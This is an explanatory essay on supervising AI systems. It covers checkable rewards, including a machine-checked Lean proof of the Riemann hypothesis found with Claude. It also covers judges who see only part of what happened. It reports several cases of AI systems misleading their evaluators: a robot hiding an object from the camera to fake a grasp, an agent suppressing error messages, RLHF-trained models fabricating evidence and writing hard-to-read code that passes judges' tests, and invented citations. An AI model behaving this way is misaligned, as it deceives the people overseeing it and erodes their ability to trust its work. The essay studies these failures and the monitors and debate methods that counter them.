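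An AI system can help a human judge without making the final decision. In the talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Jan Leike gives the example of a model that points out possible bugs in a large program. A person can check whether each bug is real far more easily than they can find it.

Something similar happened in November 2026, when the mathematician Ravi Vakil posted a 940-page draft by Alessandro Masullo that aimed to prove the Riemann hypothesis. Readers using AI models reported problems within hours, according to *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026). Finding one real error is enough to show that a proof is incomplete, which is much easier than confirming that every step is right.

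### A proof that nobody had read

The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, tightly limits how far the number of primes up to any point can differ from a known estimate. It falls under the exception that Leike and colleagues described, because whether it is true is a yes-or-no question that anyone could answer with no way to tell if the answer was correct. Nobody could demonstrate a proof to a machine either, because nobody had one.

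On 20 November 2026, the same day that Vakil posted Masullo's draft, Levent Alpöge released a different proof. Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had found it with the company's AI model Claude. It consists of about 17 million lines of Lean, a language for writing mathematics so that a computer can check every step. Torres reports that there was no written paper because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. Reading the Lean code at one line every five seconds, eight hours a day, would take about eight years.

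By the next day, mathematicians and Lean users had established that the proof was correct. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, gives four reasons for this conclusion.

1. Experts had carefully examined the formal statement of the hypothesis, which was already part of Mathlib, a shared library of mathematics written in Lean.
2. Dozens of people had run Alpöge's code through Lean without errors and obtained the same proof file.
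3. Two independent tools had confirmed that the code proved exactly the statement in Mathlib.
4. Several checking programs, written in different programming languages, had accepted the proof.

A proof checker tests whether each step follows from earlier ones under fixed rules, back to a few basic assumptions, not whether the step is useful. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, found that the proof relies only on Lean's three standard assumptions. Sutherland (2026) recorded in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that one independent checker processed the whole proof in under 28 minutes.

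People still had to judge whether the formal statement meant what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis. If it had contained a mistake, the computer could have correctly checked a proof of something else. But examining the statement and its definitions is far less work than reading the proof.

Human judgement also mattered during the search. In Alpöge's account, summarised in MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), the mathematician guided the work from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might fit together, and Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument. The search took months, and Alpöge guided Claude repeatedly, according to a *Quanta Magazine* report that Torres summarises. Lean can check whether a finished step is correct, but not whether a half-formed idea is worth months of work.

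The episode shows that people can confidently judge a machine's work even when it is far too long for anyone to read, if the machine supplies it in a form that a computer can check. It doesn't show how Anthropic trained Claude, so it doesn't count as a success for either comparisons or demonstrations.

### Letting a program give the reward

A checker can also supply the reward during training, much as progress towards the next gate did for the racing drones. In mathematics and programming, this has removed much of the need for people to write example answers or compare attempts. The basic method has three steps.

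1. The model attempts a problem several times.
2. A program checks each attempt. It may compare the final answer with a known one, run the model's code on a set of tests or pass a proof to Lean.
3. Attempts that pass earn a reward, and reinforcement learning makes similar attempts more likely.

Li, Oh and Li used a program to check answers in this way when they trained a language model on maths problems. People don't have to write solutions, so the model isn't limited by their skill, and they don't have to choose between two long calculations. There is also no learned reward model whose mistakes the policy can exploit.

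According to *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, easily checked tasks are becoming more important because reinforcement learning now works on a wide range of problems. One of its examples is a website like Instagram, which takes a team of engineers years to build but anyone can quickly test. Wentworth's argument about outsourced code suggests a limit to this example. Using the website shows whether the buttons work but may not reveal a security hole, and a reward based on tests can only teach what the tests cover.

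Checking final answers has a similar weakness, since a model can reach the right number through faulty reasoning. Lean avoids this for proofs because it checks the steps as well as the conclusion, but someone must first state the problem correctly in Lean.

The model also has to succeed occasionally. If it solves a problem 2% of the time, the chance that at least one of 16 attempts passes is 1 − 0.98¹⁶, or about 28%. If it solves the problem once in 10,000 attempts, the chance falls to about 0.16%, so there is almost never anything to reward. The first key in Montezuma's Revenge posed the same problem, and a few written solutions could help the model past it, as recorded play did in the game.

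Language models trained with checkers still depend on human examples, because they first learn from an enormous amount of human writing, including many worked solutions and programs. Checkable rewards mainly replace the extra answers people would otherwise have to write for training.

### Where people still have to choose

Much of what people ask of a language model has no answer that a program can check. Of the requests that Ouyang and colleagues used, 46% asked the model to generate text, such as a story, and another 11% asked it to brainstorm. A program can count the words in a story, but a person has to judge whether it is good, and asking people to compare answers is one way to collect that judgement.

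Written examples help show a language model what kind of response is wanted before comparisons refine its answers, as demonstrations did for robot arms. The right balance between examples and comparisons depends on how well the model already performs, since one that usually gives sensible answers needs fewer examples than GPT-3 did.

Even in mathematics, people want more than correctness. Rubinstein wrote a 265-page guide to the new proof for human readers, with help from AI models. The 22 November draft still rested on thirteen assumptions that it did not prove outright. Rubinstein also lists a shortened version of the Lean proof, dated 25 November. Lean can check whether a version is correct, but mathematicians will have to decide which explanation helps them understand why the hypothesis is true.

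## When the judge cannot see or check the result

In another 2017 experiment, people compared clips of a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp objects. The robot learned to put its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only seemed to be holding the object. OpenAI described this in its announcement of the backflip experiment.

In a flat picture, a hand in front of an object can look much like a hand gripping it. People preferred clips that looked like successful grasps, so the reward model scored those clips highly and reinforcement learning made them more common. The robot did not need to plan a deception for this to happen. Covering the object was probably also easier than gripping it, so the robot would have found that behavior sooner.

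OpenAI fixed the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which helped people judge depth. The lines helped people spot this fake, but might not have helped them spot a hand that closed around an object too loosely to lift it.

### Why more answers don't help

Suppose a real grasp looks successful in 80% of clips, because the fingers sometimes hide the object, and a fake one looks successful in 95%. These numbers are invented. A judge compares one clip of each and picks the one that looks successful. Exactly one of them can look successful in two ways:

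- The fake looks successful and the real grasp doesn't, with probability 0.95 × 0.20 = 0.19.
- The real grasp looks successful and the fake doesn't, with probability 0.80 × 0.05 = 0.04.

The fake therefore wins 0.19 / (0.19 + 0.04), or about 83%, of the pairs in which one clip looks better. In the other 77% of pairs, the clips look equally good or equally bad. Even if the judge calls all of those ties, and each tie counts as half a vote for each clip, the fake gets 57.5% of the total vote.

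Collecting more labels doesn't correct this. A hundred pairs give about 23 clear choices, so chance could easily move the fake's share 15 points up or down. With 10,000 pairs, the margin shrinks to about 1.5 points, but the share still centres on 83%, so the extra labels give the reward model stronger but misleading evidence that the fake is better. Allowing for random mistakes, as the 2017 method did, doesn't help either, because the mistakes here mostly favour the fake.

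A better view helps the judge. If depth lines reduced how often the fake grasp looked successful to 10% and changed nothing else, the judge would pick the real grasp in 0.72 / (0.72 + 0.02), or 97%, of the clear choices.

### What a partial view rewards

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) proves a general result about judges who see only part of what happens, under three main assumptions.

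1. The policy has access to the full situation, but the judge sees only a partial record, such as a video or a log. The same events always produce the same record.
2. The judge forms a belief about what happened and compares the scores they would expect given that belief. Their choices follow the same kind of formula as in the backflip experiment.
3. The learning system has unlimited answers, but treats them as if the judge had seen everything.

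Training then favours the policy that looks best to the judge. If that policy isn't truly the best, and the truly best policy doesn't look best, the learned policy must have at least one of two faults.

The first is deceptive inflation, in which the judge overrates the policy more than they would overrate the best one, and the policy looks better as a result. Lang and colleagues give the example of an AI agent that installs software and can hide error messages. Hiding them improves the agent's rating if the judge doesn't suspect a hidden failure. The fake grasp fits the same pattern. The definition depends only on what the judge believes, so it applies whether or not the system intends to deceive.

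The other fault is overjustification, in which the policy produces a worse result to stop the judge from underrating its behavior. Lang and colleagues compare this to a student who spends the whole of a weekly hour with an adviser explaining last week's work, when fifteen minutes would be enough. The adviser ends up better informed, but there is no time left to plan the next step.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, restate part of this as an inequality. If a worse policy looks best, then

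its evaluation error − the best policy's evaluation error ≥ the true difference in quality,

where the evaluation error is how good a policy looks minus how good it is. In the invented example, count a real grasp as worth 1 and a fake as worth 0. The real grasp looks successful 80% of the time, so its error is 0.80 − 1 = −0.20, while the fake's error is 0.95. The difference of 1.15 is larger than the true difference of 1, so the fake wins. The camera view therefore doesn't have to be perfect. It only has to make the fake look successful less than 80% of the time.

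### When the answers are enough

A learner could also correct for the judge's limited view if it had an accurate model of what the judge believes on seeing each record. Lang and colleagues worked out when such a model would be enough. If two outcomes produce the same record, the judge's answers depend only on the average of the two outcomes' scores, weighted by how likely the judge thinks each outcome is.

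Suppose an installation succeeds, and the log looks the same whether or not the agent suppressed error messages. A judge who thinks the two cases are equally likely would give the same answers if both had a true score of 5 as if suppressing the messages scored 10 and leaving them on scored 0, because the average is 5 either way. A learner that settled on the second pair of scores would suppress error messages on purpose, and further comparisons could not correct it.

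In other situations, there is no ambiguity because the same moments also occur in records that the judge can tell apart. In four small tests with a simulated judge, the standard method never found the best policy, while a method that accounted for the judge's beliefs found it in three, once by luck. If there is no ambiguity, small errors about the judge's beliefs cause only small errors in the score. But real people's beliefs differ, and nobody has a complete list of them.

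*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, a 2025 follow-up, suggests a simpler approach for some cases, which is to train the reward model only on what the judge saw, so that the model connects each answer with the evidence behind it. In theory, the model could then apply the same standard to the full record, which would show that the hand was empty.

### Judges misled by arguments and programs

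*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training on human approval makes a language model's mistakes harder to spot. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the general name for methods like the one that produced the backflip.

In one task, the model answered a question about a long passage and argued for its answer. Thirty-five judges, all experienced readers, could consult the passage and had three minutes to decide which of two answers was right. In the other task, the model wrote a program, and ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to decide whether it worked, during which they could run it on their own tests. The researchers trained two versions of the question-answering model, one with a reward model for that task and the other with a general reward model based on people's preferences between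 chatbots. They rewarded the programming model for writing programs that passed the two easiest tests for each problem, which imitated how the judges checked programs.

| Task and source of the reward | Judges' error rate before and after training | Wrong answers that judges accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward model | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
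| Programs, two easy tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

With the task-specific reward model, the judges did worse than guessing. They approved of the trained models' answers more often, but the answers were hardly more correct. The judges spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests, so less effort doesn't explain this result.

The trained question-answering models invented more convincing evidence and contradicted themselves less. The trained programming model wrote tangled, hard-to-read code, so judges relied on tests they wrote themselves. One of its faulty programs passed every test a judge wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The untrained model's attempt at the same problem passed 58.3% of the full set but usually would have failed a judge's first test.

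However, Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll found serious problems in the code, which they describe in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts). The reward models weren't given the passage, so they could reward an argument for sounding right but couldn't check it. The software also cut the passages so short during training that 86% to 88% of the questions became unanswerable. The model therefore had little opportunity to earn reward by being correct.

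A rerun of the version with the general reward model used full passages, a newer language model and some other changes. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original setup it had fallen slightly. Another run kept the other changes but again hid the passages from the reward model and shortened them for the language model. Accuracy barely improved, though it didn't fall as the reward rose. The missing text therefore explains why the model failed to learn the task, but it may not be the only reason for the original result.

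The rerun covered one of the three setups and had no human judges. The researchers who ran it don't dispute that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead. The original study is still good evidence that people can accept polished wrong answers, but it gives a poor estimate of how much normal training adds to the problem. Its programming result may also be inflated, because the software cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited program length, which may have encouraged dense code.

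### What newer studies find

Later studies also found that training can raise ratings while making answers more misleading. In *Machine Bullshit* (2025), training on feedback raised the share of answers with a perfect rating to more than 80%. On a test of political neutrality, it also increased vague wording by about 10% and empty rhetoric by about 6%.

A made-up citation, like the fake grasp, looks as good as a real one until someone checks it. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) tested models on 900 questions about law, science and medicine. The rate of invented citations was 4.8% in models that had only learned to predict text and 56.7% in versions with further training. A simple preference model that took citations into account without checking whether they existed preferred the further-trained models' answers 86% of the time, mainly because those answers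 contained more citations.

But nobody changed the reward during training to see whether that changed the number of fake citations. The further-trained models may just have been better at following an instruction to provide sources. Naboulsi therefore answers the title's question with "possibly, but not proven." The models had 8 to 72 billion parameters and were free to download, so the figures may not apply to the leading commercial models.

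### Seeing the result and still misjudging it

People who were fooled by the fake grasp lacked information. Even a robotics expert could have made the same mistake, and a second camera might have helped someone with no expertise avoid it. A judge can also have all the information and still be unable to evaluate it, as when someone reads a whole program and misses a security hole.

Time limits can make it hard to tell whether a judge could not see the result or could not check it. In Wen and colleagues' study, readers had the entire passage, but three minutes was not enough to use it well. Other people had established the correct answers with no time limit, so the task was within human ability. Short clips can also leave out context, as they may have done in the Atari game Qbert.

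The difference is clearer with software that judges robots. In *CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a robot had to open the middle of three drawers, and an automated judge called Robometer scored each attempt from eight video frames. Before training, the robot opened the correct drawer 17% of the time and the upper one 14% of the time. Training on Robometer's scores raised both rates by 10 to 11 percentage points.

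The video showed which drawer had opened, so Robometer had the information it needed. But when the researchers changed the instruction to name the upper drawer, it still gave higher scores to attempts that opened the middle one. It could detect that a drawer was opening, but not whether it was the one named in the instruction.

Robometer did score successes slightly higher than wrong drawers, 0.64 to 0.61 on average. But most attempts opened nothing and scored far lower. With a penalty like the one that Stiennon and colleagues used for summaries, the ideal trained policy makes each attempt's

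new probability proportional to old probability × exp(score / β).

Suppose β is 0.5 and each attempt gets the average score of its group, which is about 0.18 for the attempts that opened nothing. The formula then predicts that successes will rise to 30% and attempts that open the wrong drawer to 23%, with both replacing attempts that scored worse. Someone who tracked only the success rate would think training had gone well.

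The same thing happened on a physical robot. It opened the wrong drawer in 8% of trials before training and 24% afterwards, compared with 10% after training with the simulator's exact record of whether the task was complete.

AI judges can also have trouble with written work. *Tampered ML* (2026) tested whether leading models could choose the sounder of two experimental designs that differed by one planted flaw. The models missed many of the flaws, and the order of the designs affected their answers. They saw both designs in full, so the errors did not come from missing information.

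### Better views, more time and expert judges

When a judge can't see enough, the simplest remedy is to show more of what happened. Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *MVR*, filmed simulated robots from four sides, because the body can hide a limb from a single camera. Their automated judge also tended to score the same movement higher from the front, where more of it was visible. Extra angles would also help people judge a drone's loop.

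Luo, Xu and colleagues improved the drawer judge by hiding from it any changes to objects the instruction had not named. After each attempt, they copied the simulator's state, moved those objects back to their starting positions and rendered the frames again. A wrongly opened drawer then appeared closed and earned no credit. On the physical robot, the rate of opening wrong drawers fell from 24% to 11%, while the success rate stayed about the same. This method works only when training takes place in a simulator, where software can move the objects back.

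They also suggest a check before training. Someone watches the untrained robot's attempts and labels the successes, the wrong-drawer attempts and the other failures. If the automated judge gives the wrong-drawer attempts a higher average score than the attempts they could replace, training will probably make them more common. This rule was right in all nine tests, and in seven of them the prediction was made before training started. The check took 120 to 512 labelled attempts, while a training run used 5,040.

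A judge with more time can look more carefully or wait for the consequences. *RLHS* (2025) proposes collecting judgements after the outcome is known, when people are less uncertain and harder to influence. A judge who waits until the robot lifts its hand will see whether it has grasped the object. But the consequences of medical advice or a business plan may take years to appear, which is too late for most training.

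Expert judges help when other judges lack the skill to evaluate the result. OpenAI noted in 2017 that its method could be only as good as the judge's sense of correct behaviour. But the judges in Wen and colleagues' study were already experienced, and hiring experts makes comparisons more expensive, so comparisons lose some of their advantage over demonstrations. In mathematics, machine-checked proofs avoid much of the problem.

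### Help from other models

Another AI model can help the judge by searching for evidence, pointing out mistakes or arguing against an answer, but people may trust it when it is wrong. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind study, compared several kinds of help for people judging whether individual sentences written by Gemini models were factually accurate.

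An AI fact-checker was right about 87.7% of the 1,918 sentences. Individual people were right 75.1% of the time, and their majority vote was right 80.6% of the time. But people did better on the 280 sentences the AI was least confident about. The researchers gave those sentences to new groups, most of which received some help from the AI.

People working alone were right 69.3% of the time. Those who saw search results and quotations selected by the AI reached 73.3%, the only significant improvement. This evidence helped when the AI's verdict was right and did no measurable harm when it was wrong. Showing the verdict together with the AI's reasoning or confidence made people more likely to repeat its mistakes. Showing people two AI arguments for opposite answers didn't improve accuracy.

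The most accurate arrangement used the AI's verdict when the AI's confidence was high and otherwise took a majority vote of people who had seen the evidence. It was right 91.3% of the time, 3.6 points better than the AI alone. However, the evidence stopped helping once the group had more practice, and showing people the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence then made them less accurate than they were without help.

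People may also fail to notice that a helper is unreliable. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had participants discuss reasoning questions with an AI adviser. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they followed a consistently correct adviser 67% of the time and a consistently wrong one 21% of the time. Without that feedback, the correct adviser persuaded them 38% of the time and the wrong one 48%. People who judge an AI system's work usually don't get such feedback, because there would be little need for a judge if the correct answers were already available.

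A debate gives the judge a reason to doubt each side. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), AI debates raised people's accuracy on claims about COVID-19 from 63.2% to 70.1%. A single adviser lowered it from 63.4% to 55.9% among people with mainstream views. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports that debate raised human accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while a single adviser made no significant difference. These judges were still wrong more than 40% of the time after a debate. Among AI judges, debate helped GPT-5.2 but seemed to make Claude Sonnet 4 less accurate.

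Models can also check each other without a person reading every record. Li and colleagues trained a monitor that reads the full record of what an AI agent did and writes criticisms of it. A second model checks these criticisms against the record, and the agent loses reward only for those the second model confirms. This reduced deception more than the best alternative did, even when the monitor was much weaker than the agent. However, the agents had only 4 to 8 billion parameters, and the method depends on the second model being right often enough.

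It is unclear how well these methods will work with much stronger systems. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites tests of oversight in four games, including debate and a search for hidden flaws in code. Every method succeeded less often as the supervised system became stronger, although debate held up best. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found no documented case of a leading AI company using such methods in production.
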